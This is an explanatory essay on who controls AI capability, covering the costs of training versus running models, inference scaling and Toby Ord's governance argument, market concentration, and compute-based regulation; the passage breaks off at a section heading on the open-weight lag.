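# Few train frontier AI, many run it: who controls capability at each layer

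## What it takes to train a model and what it takes to run one

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its ability is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Only a handful of organisations train frontier models, the ones at or near the highest measured general capability at a given date. Far more organisations, and many individuals, run models. How much influence this larger group has over what AI can do, and for whom, depends on what training and running a model each require and on who holds the weights.

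### Making a model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, splits the life of a model into three stages: pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, software feeds the model text with the next token missing. A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and produces, about the length of a short word. The software compares the model's guess with the real token, adjusts the weights to make the right guess slightly more likely, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but does not dependably answer questions.

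Post-training usually starts with worked examples of good answers, moves on to pairs of better and worse answers, and finishes with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Maths and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

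Few developers publish a full log of how they trained a model. The Allen Institute for AI did so for a mid-sized model with 32 billion weights, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timings. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter rounds, one on long documents, added two or three days. Post-training took about nine more days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find settings that worked. The whole process took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

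*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study, estimated that the chips for a model such as GPT-4 or Gemini cost tens of millions of dollars and the staff tens of millions more. It also found that the cost of the most computation-heavy training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016.

Training works best when all the chips are in one data centre, because they adjust a single set of weights and must keep exchanging results. It also needs good data. Ord argues that high-quality data is scarce even though text is not, citing an estimate that the internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4 was trained on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its use of pirated books.

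A new model costs more than the full price of its training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of three developers' final runs with each firm's total spending on computation for research and development. The final runs took about 10% at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The sample is small and the estimates have wide error bars, but final runs were a minority of spending across budgets from $141 million to $5 billion. This also suggests why followers can spend less than pioneers, since they already know which experiments worked.

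Continuing to train an existing model's weights for a new purpose takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. The stages that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists for a model aimed at Indian languages add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 1.4 million for Olmo 3. The comparison is loose because the smaller figure leaves out failed runs and tests and comes from newer chips, but these differences probably don't explain the whole 26-fold gap. This approach produces a variant of an existing model, so it works only if someone has already trained a good base model and released its weights.

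Reinforcement learning makes training and running harder to separate, because every attempt at a practice problem is itself inference. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the adaptation of two models to Cantonese. In the main reinforcement stage, generating attempts took 81% of the time of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all other kinds of training combined. Reinforcement learning took only 763 of the Indian-language model's 53,000 hours, so its share depends heavily on how much of it a developer chooses to do. Ord calls this use of computation inference-during-training, as distinct from inference-at-deployment, the computation that goes into answering users.

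### Running it

Running a model requires its weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, and electricity. When a request arrives, the server processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the weights from memory for every token. Operators process many users' requests together so that each pass through the weights serves all of them. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models on six kinds of machine, from a desktop with a single 32-gigabyte graphics card to a server with eight H100s. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, can easily be spread across many locations.

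Training and inference also differ in how their costs grow with use. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Olmo 3's $2.75 million comes to $2.75 an answer if spread over a million answers, and about a quarter of a cent if spread over a billion. Inference costs keep rising with use because each new answer takes more chip time. Ord compares the traditional business of language models to software, which has a large upfront cost and a low cost for each extra customer, a structure that tends to leave an industry with only a few firms.

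The small costs of running a model add up, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI computing, compared them with the cost of training in an older essay, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The essay used a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took something like 10 trillion tokens, each about three times as expensive as a token at inference, so the two bills were roughly equal. Later figures look similar. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training computation, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between inference and all research and training.

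### What reasoning models do differently

An ordinary model starts its answer straight away, while a reasoning model first generates a long working-out in which it may try an approach, check it, drop it and try another. Developers train models to do this in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI demonstrated the gains from this method with o1 in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon applied it to a model whose weights anyone could download. Inference works the same way for both kinds of model, but a reasoning model generates many more tokens, one after another.

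*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a small Qwen model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With the same weights, turning reasoning on increased the tokens used per question from 1,943 to 8,728 and the share of correct answers from 53.0% to 77.1%. Yang and Armour compared 44 such pairs, with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning raised energy use about 3.7-fold on average.

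Users often don't see a model's reasoning tokens, but the customer still pays for them. In tests for *Switchcraft* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano produced an average of 272 output tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested several models on the same set of language tasks, and reasoning accounted for 28% to 81% of the total cost, depending on the model.

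Not every task benefits enough from step-by-step reasoning to justify it. The Olmo team also released a version that skips this step because they judged that everyday chat needs speed more than depth. The term "reasoning" also covers several developments. Epoch AI notes that longer computation at run time, heavier reinforcement learning and models that produce reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the gains that followed.

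### Who does what

Developers train models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek are among the best known. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of clouds and data centres, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers rent their chips to customers, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as search and advertising. Smaller AI clouds, called neoclouds, mostly rent out chips. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave.

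Inference providers typically run models they did not train, on chips they own or rent, and sell the output by the token. A gateway such as OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many models and hosts, so it can observe which ones developers choose. *The State of AI*, a newsletter from the venture-capital firm a16z, draws on OpenRouter's data.

Last come people and companies who run models on their own machines. Epoch AI reckons that models small enough for a personal computer are within reach of billions of people. Larger models take real money: Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, put the five-year cost of a server with eight recent Nvidia chips at $1.013 million, including power and maintenance, or 38 cents a minute whether or not anyone is using it. (All three work for Lenovo, which sells servers.)

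One company can have several of these roles. Google trains models, owns chips that it rents to Anthropic, a competitor, and hosts other developers' models on its cloud.

### Resale and control

A closed model's weights are held only by its developer and the cloud providers it authorises, and everyone else uses the model as a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. A few developers, including the Olmo team, also publish the training data and code, so that others can study the training or, if they have access to enough chips, repeat it.

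In plural resale, several clouds sell the same closed model. They may compete on reliability or on how well they fit with a buyer's other software, but they all depend on one developer's permission, and none can pass the weights to another seller. OpenAI's models, for example, are sold by OpenAI itself, through Microsoft's Azure and through Amazon's Bedrock. The clouds' role still matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI shares in the revenue from the copies Microsoft runs but has no operational control over those machines.

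Suppose ten hosts download the same open-weight model. Subject to the licence, each can change the price, retrain the weights, allow longer reasoning or refuse a customer without asking the developer. If nine drop the model, the tenth can keep running it. This is plural control, but it can be weaker than it looks. If eight of the ten rent their chips from one cloud, that cloud has leverage over all eight. Plural control also covers only the released version, since the developer may keep the next one closed.

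"Control over capability" therefore covers four powers that different actors can hold: creating a capability, running it at full strength, withholding it, and setting its price.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The developer | The developer; others can adapt the weights |
| Run at full strength | The developer and its authorised clouds; customers up to the limits they set | Anyone with the weights and enough chips |
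| Withhold | The developer, for everyone; a cloud, for its own customers | No single actor once copies have spread; a host can refuse only its own customers |
| Set the price | The developer, with some room for the clouds | Each host, under pressure from the others |

Only with reasoning models did the ability to run a model at full strength become separate from access to the model. Before then, every user got much the same computation per answer, so anyone with access to a model could use its full capability. *The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, stresses that one set of weights now gives qualitatively different results depending on the budget for running it. Ord's example is a hard mathematics problem that gets 1,000 times as much computation as a simple one.

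In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. He thinks the era when everyone used the same AI is over, and cited a new OpenAI tier at ten times the price. Someone can have the weights of an excellent model but lack the chips to get the best results from it. Theorists disagree about whether this returns power to the owners of chips.

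### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-firm share, the largest firm's portion of some total. The choice of total matters a great deal. Take an invented market with three firms:

| | Tokens sold in a month | Price per million | Customers' spending | Chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 trillion (20%) | $10 | $200 million (71%) | 300,000 (30%) |
| Firm B | 50 trillion (50%) | $1 | $50 million (18%) | 100,000 (10%) |
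| Firm C | 30 trillion (30%) | $1 | $30 million (11%) | 600,000 (60%) |

The largest firm's share is 50% measured by tokens, 71% by spending and 60% by chips, and a different firm leads on each measure. Firm A sells an expensive model, firm B sells a cheap one in bulk, and firm C probably makes most of its money by renting chips to the other two.

Reasoning especially distorts the token column. If firm B turned it on and its output grew 4.5 times, as in the Qwen test, its share of tokens would rise from 50% to about 82% without any new customers. Token counts are also a poor guide to the resources used to generate them. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by tokens generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use.

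When a cloud resells a developer's model, it is unclear which of them to credit with the spending. Rented chips raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's ownership estimates assign them to the cloud that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, barely appear there, while its separate estimates of use place them among the largest. Adding the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by a further 25% or so. Gateway data covers even less, since it includes only traffic that passes through the gateway and misses customers who buy directly from a developer and people who run models at home.

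## Theory: why more run-time computation might spread or concentrate power

Much of the debate over running costs and power is a response to Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University. He published his argument in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and revised it that October into a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation.

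Ord starts by observing that more pre-training seemed to be bringing smaller gains. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times the computation of GPT-4, that its improvements were hard to see, and that within about a month of launch OpenAI announced plans to withdraw it. Meanwhile, o1 had shown that a model could do better on hard maths by spending longer on each problem. Ord asks what changes if developers keep increasing computation but use it to run models rather than pre-train them.

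He admits that people dispute the premise. The February version assumed pre-training would level off at about GPT-4's standard, and the October version raised this to GPT-5's. He also softened several conclusions, and now says that securing a model's weights becomes only "somewhat" less valuable. The argument is therefore conditional, and strongest where pre-training has slowed.

It also needs an exchange rate between inference and pre-training. Drawing on earlier studies, Ord estimates that ten times more inference on a task helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference equals about a 25-fold increase in pre-training. The gains often level off after a few factors of ten and are largest on tasks with checkable answers.

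### When the extra computation goes into answers

After training a frontier model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions. If they can run one million, giving every task 100 times as much computation would reduce that to 10,000. Ord points out that one could also picture this as a million copies working 100 times more slowly. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so this slowdown would leave them at human speed at best.

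The factor of 100 overstates the loss if the alternative is an equally capable model that relied on pre-training, because that model would be larger and cost more to run. Ord's appendix gives a way to correct for this. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data in step, so 25 times more pre-training means about five times as many weights, and each token costs about five times as much to generate. Compared with that larger model, a developer can run about one-twentieth as many copies of the inference-heavy model, which is still a large drop.

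Weights are worth less to people who can't afford to run them well. When most of the computation went into pre-training, a developer that released a model had already paid for most of its ability. If the ability comes from long reasoning, users have to supply the chips themselves, an arrangement Ord described to 80,000 Hours as "bring your own compute". Someone who steals a model to serve millions of users also has to supply the chips, so they avoid only the training cost, and the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year.

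A thief with a narrow aim, such as getting help with a chemical weapon, has only a few questions to ask and can use a lot of computation on each, so even a fairly weak model might be good enough. Ord is unsure how much this matters, since anyone with enormous computing power could have trained their own model.

Longer reasoning also divides users by what they can pay. A tier that costs ten times as much as the one below brings in twice the revenue if a fifth of customers move up to it, and less revenue if fewer than a tenth do. Developers might stop adding expensive tiers if few people want them. Ord worries more about computation that developers don't sell. A developer could use a million times the usual amount of computation on a problem of its own, and nobody outside would know what the model had been capable of.

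### Fixed costs and running costs

Ord's claim about industry structure depends on the balance between what a firm pays once and what it pays for every answer. His appendix approximates the computation a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, he uses N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. On those figures, running the model overtakes pre-training once it has given about ten billion answers. If each answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the crossover comes at 100 million answers.

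Two invented firms illustrate the effect on competition. Each pre-trains such a model, but the large firm sells a billion answers and the small firm sells 100 million. The table measures computation in units of one ordinary 1,000-token answer and leaves out post-training.

| | Pre-training, per answer | Running, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, ordinary answers | 10 | 1 | 11 |
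| Small firm, ordinary answers | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Large firm, answers 100 times longer | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Small firm, answers 100 times longer | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With ordinary answers, the small firm's costs are about nine times the large firm's, so it cannot compete on price, but with long answers its costs are less than twice as high. Ord's comparison with software then no longer fits, and he suggests hammers instead, because each hammer costs money to make.

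The table also shows why free weights might matter less when answers are long. A host that downloads an equally good open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training, which would save the large firm 10 units out of 11 on ordinary answers but only 10 out of 110 on long ones. Open weights keep most of their value for people who use a model lightly. The small firm would still halve its costs on long answers, and someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the running cost approached the cost of training.

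This assumes that both firms pay the same for chips and use them equally well. If a larger fleet can serve each token more cheaply, long answers would strengthen the large firm's position.

The formula also implies that firms with many users have a reason to avoid long answers. When most of a firm's computation goes to running its model, ten times more inference raises the total nearly tenfold, while ten times more pre-training raises it only about threefold. These firms therefore save money by building as much ability as they can into the weights.

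### When the extra computation goes into training

A developer can also use heavy inference before release. The simplest method is to have a reasoning model work at length on maths and programming problems, check its solutions automatically, and add the best ones to the next model's training data. If a lack of good data is holding pre-training back, this could get it growing again.

Ord thinks that repeating the process could achieve more. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer first amplifies a model by letting it use a lot of inference, so that it performs better than it could unaided. The developer then distills this improvement by training a new model to produce the better answers directly. The next round starts with the new model.

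DeepMind used this method to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network could estimate, without looking ahead, which moves were promising and who was likely to win. DeepMind amplified the network by using it to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations before every move. After each batch of 25,000 games, the network trained on the moves the search had favoured and on who had won. Within 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to nil. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games at an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network alone still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

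These ratings give some support to both sides of the argument about control. The trained network played at a professional level without search, so anyone with a copy could have played at that level using little computation. But searching at run time added more than 2,000 points, so a player with enough computing power to search would have easily beaten one who had only the network.

If the method worked for language models, the improvements would come from computation that only developers control. Ord writes that it could fail by plateauing early, needing a larger model at every round or taking years of engineering. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with it on language models, which he counted as a reason for doubt. Most of what people want from a language model also lacks a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

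Reinforcement learning may also be a poor use of computation. xAI reportedly used about as much computation on it as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model, and Ord saw little improvement as a result. He later argued, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data is limited and that the technique has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

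### Five predictions

Ord's argument yields five predictions that evidence could support or undermine.

1. Advantage moves from whoever holds the weights to whoever holds the chips. Hosts with the same weights should then give noticeably different results, depending on how much computation they can afford.
2. Higher running costs weaken the software-like economies of scale and leave room for smaller firms. More firms should be able to sell good answers, and small ones should be able to charge about as little as large ones.
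3. Richer users get more capability from the same model. Performance should keep rising with spending over a wide range, and on tasks that people care about.
4. Open weights matter somewhat less. Free weights should save hosts a smaller share of their costs, and a good open-weight model should no longer be enough to match what a closed model's best-paying customers get.
5. If the extra computation goes into training, advantage returns to the developers. New models should then improve even when users spend no more on each answer.

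The fifth prediction would partly undo the first and fourth. Once a developer has trained an ability into the weights, anyone with a copy can use it with little run-time computation, so the decision to release or withhold those weights matters a great deal again.

### Does the higher cost last?

The first four predictions all assume that AI systems need more computation to do the same amount of useful work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people can confuse this with AI systems doing larger tasks. An agent that completes an eight-hour job uses more tokens than one that completes a ten-minute job because the job is bigger. The post reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost.

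On that definition, the effect may not have started. In a related analysis, Redwood Research compared the cost of successive frontier models with that of human labour, using tasks of the length each model could complete half the time, and found no rise in relative cost. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle kept doubling about every three months. Ord, however, had found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier systems is rising exponentially. If Redwood is right, a given stock of chips does at least as much human-equivalent work as before, and the hundredfold drop in copies is still hypothetical.

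Falling prices are another reason for doubt. Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching any particular level of ability drops quickly. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested a rate of somewhat less than tenfold a year, which would cancel out a hundredfold increase in cost in a little over two years. Ord expects prices to stop falling eventually, though he doesn't know at what level. Until then, people with lots of chips would get each new ability first, and everyone else later.

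Their lead might also become less useful. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that inference can substitute for training at a steady rate, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If so, inference has the same diminishing returns as pre-training, and each further doubling of chips brings a smaller improvement. The paper allows that inference might be qualitatively different, in which case the conclusion wouldn't hold.

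### Can small firms compete on other people's chips?

The first two predictions point in opposite directions, since one gives power to whoever owns the chips and the other makes room for firms that own few. In the table above, the small firm's relative position improves greatly when answers get longer. But its total need for computation also doubles, because serving 100 million long answers takes as much computation as pre-training did, and this makes the firm more dependent on its chip supplier.

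Smaller firms would thrive only if they could rent chips from more than one supplier at close to the price large owners pay, had access to a good model, and could serve it at about the same cost per token as larger firms. Chip owners would gain power only if chips stayed scarce, long reasoning kept improving answers, and the owners had a reason to keep capacity for themselves or charge rivals more for it.

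More run-time computation could spread power at one layer and concentrate it at another, with many firms selling answers and a few supplying the chips. Wiblin suggested this to Ord, reasoning that if several developers have similar models, the profit goes to whoever makes the scarce hardware. Ord thought that sounded about right, because one company dominates the supply of the most powerful chips and can charge something like a monopoly price. So the power to set prices could end up with a firm that neither trains frontier models nor serves them to the public.

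Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, a policy research organisation, argues that countries with more chips have an advantage even when their rivals' models are as good. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this mattered less than it seemed, because a country with few chips can put enough of them into one excellent model but can't support as many developers or serve as many users. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on the stock of chips, and suggests that the ability to deploy them at scale might be the best measure of leadership. He put America's advantage at roughly ten to one, although the shares in the accompanying chart, 77% and 12%, come to about six to one.

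Reasoning models strengthen this argument. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, occupying chips that could have served other people. A developer short of chips might reach one million users instead of ten million. It would then collect less data and revenue, and could buy fewer chips for the next model.

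Export controls stop Chinese companies from freely buying the best American chips, while a small American company can rent them. Heim's reasoning therefore carries over from countries to firms only to the extent that something else restricts rental, such as a shortage or a cloud provider's preference for its own models.

Small models also weaken the link between chips and access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions that people can run on their own machines. These users don't need a cloud service, at least for tasks a small model can handle. People who use cheap online services don't have to buy hardware, but they depend on a platform, often a foreign one, and the paper argues that this dependence remains however low the price falls.

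### Firms that own several layers

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, finds competition among models but concentration in almost every surrounding market. It counts nine developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best available quality at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they usually hold that position for only a few months.

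The rise in entrants fits the prediction that smaller firms will find room in the market, but it doesn't show that higher running costs are the reason. The OECD attributes the rise partly to open-source development, which lowered the cost of entry.

The economists still expect the risks to competition to grow. In 2023 three firms had 74% of the cloud market, and Nvidia had about 90% of the GPU market. A company that owns a cloud, a model and a popular product can favour itself at every step, for example by bundling its model with software that customers already use. The OECD also lists economies of scale in inference as well as in training, which contradicts Ord's comparison of the industry to one that sells hammers. The OECD does not estimate their size, so resolving this disagreement requires knowing what it costs to serve a model at different scales.

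The developer of a closed model often sells access to firms whose products compete with its own assistant or coding tool. Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that such a developer can hurt these rivals without charging them more. It can answer their requests more slowly, reject more of them, or rule these firms ineligible for a new feature. When the model chooses which tools to use, the developer can steer it towards the company's own tools.

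They expect small, persistent disadvantages more than outright refusals. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can be profitable because some of the rivals' customers move to the developer's own product. The developer may even prefer that weakened rivals survive, since a wide choice of applications keeps customers on its platform.

Besanson and Celani treat a model service as a bottleneck only if customers can't easily switch, the seller competes with them, and the seller can worsen their service without changing the price. They also propose a test in which an auditor compares the speed and failure rates of the seller's own products with those of similar outside customers in the same region, on the same paid tier and under the same load. A gap of more than 15% over a week, in the slowest responses or in rejected requests, would call for an explanation. The explanation might be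 innocent, such as the seller's products running closer to its chips. The essay reports no such measurements, so it leaves open whether any seller worsens competitors' service in this way.

Reasoning models would give a seller like this more power over its customers. Long answers occupy chips for longer, which makes a place near the front of the queue more valuable. The seller could also make a rival's product worse by limiting its reasoning tokens, without changing the price per token. Customers of an open-weight model could respond by moving to another host or running the model themselves. This is a reason to expect open weights to matter more as reasoning models spread, contrary to Ord's fourth prediction.

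### Laws that measure training

Several laws identify risky models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold along with a company's revenue. These rules are based on the assumption that whoever does the largest training runs controls the most dangerous capabilities.

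Extra inference weakens that assumption. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. That is an extrapolation, but real models have come close to posing the same problem. *The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well under the EU's threshold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates that the advantage of reasoning models on some science and maths tests is equivalent to about ten times more training computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that a model's abilities also depend on the tools its users give it, such as web search.

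Counting inference towards the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Ord compares the present rules to a ban on a class of weapon, and says that covering inference would force regulators to police how people use the weapon rather than the weapon itself. Heavy use can also be hard to detect. Using a million times the usual 1,000 tokens on a single question would take a billion tokens, only about a ten-thousandth of what GPT-4 processed in training.

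Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with the most training also benefit from longer reasoning, and the most capable systems will probably still use large amounts of computation. He suggests that regulators assess models with a generous inference budget, and notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference. Regulators could also add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would complicate the rule.

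In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) also keeps thresholds as a first filter and asks what regulators could do once a model is in use. He rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring models, verifying what is running and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent but rest on judgement.

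Those ratings assume a company that cooperates and users without great resources. Ansari judges none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models itself, and people who retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. He also based the ratings on what four commercial providers offer, so they are of little use for judging open-weight models on private machines, where no provider can monitor the user or refuse a request.

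## Estimates of who can train at the frontier

Theories about chips and weights depend partly on how many organisations can train a frontier model, which outsiders mostly have to estimate.

### How outsiders measure a training run

Training compute is easiest to estimate when developers publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table of models.

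Other estimates are less certain. For GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, Epoch AI had a published count of ten trillion tokens but took the model's size, 200 billion weights, from an unsourced guess. The resulting estimate, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would halve if the model were half as big. When a developer gives too little information for even this kind of estimate, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores, so estimates made this way can't serve as evidence that more computation produces better scores.

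To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu divide the total FLOP by the work a chip actually does in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that pre-training gets 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, the estimated cost is about $25 million at the middle of those ranges, and $12 million and $56 million at the extremes.

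The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions it would cost about $1.3 billion, though a developer with newer chips would pay less. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold.

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how good the model is. The table below lists some of Epoch AI's estimates alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

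| Model | Released | Weights | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
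| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Closed | No estimate | 158.2 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training computation. Six months after Grok 4 came out, a Chinese open-weight model matched Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth of its computation. Epoch AI marks the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but most of that gap would remain even if the figures were far off.

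No outside estimate of training computation seems to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026, so any figure from someone outside the developer would be a guess. Epoch AI's table has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September 2026 its key findings still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run.

Data centres give a better idea of what developers could have done. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. A hundred days at that speed would total about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly five times the compute used to train Grok 4. The capacity for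 a much larger run therefore already existed, whether or not anyone used it for one.

Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the largest known site, but this may be out of date. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's updates, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

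### The leaders and the firms behind them

Three developers have clearly held the top ECI score since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI has held it most often. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and again with Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second at 164. Fable 5.1 appears to have led until Astra came out, and it still led on software engineering alone.

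xAI might be a fourth. Grok 4's score of 147.4 is a hair above the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, the best-known model before it, so xAI may have led for the month before GPT-5. The margin of error on both scores is several points, and nobody should build much on a difference of 0.1.

A few more companies have the resources to compete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the five largest frontier developers. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about three points behind the leader at the time.

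The Chinese developers come next, and most of them publish their weights. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also in this group. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The French company Mistral also trains its own models and has published the weights of many of them, but it has far less computing power than the leaders.

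Perhaps a dozen firms can train a model within a year of the frontier, and three or four have set the frontier. The OECD counted 47 developers in April 2026, but many of them sell cheaper or weaker models.

### The open-weight lag

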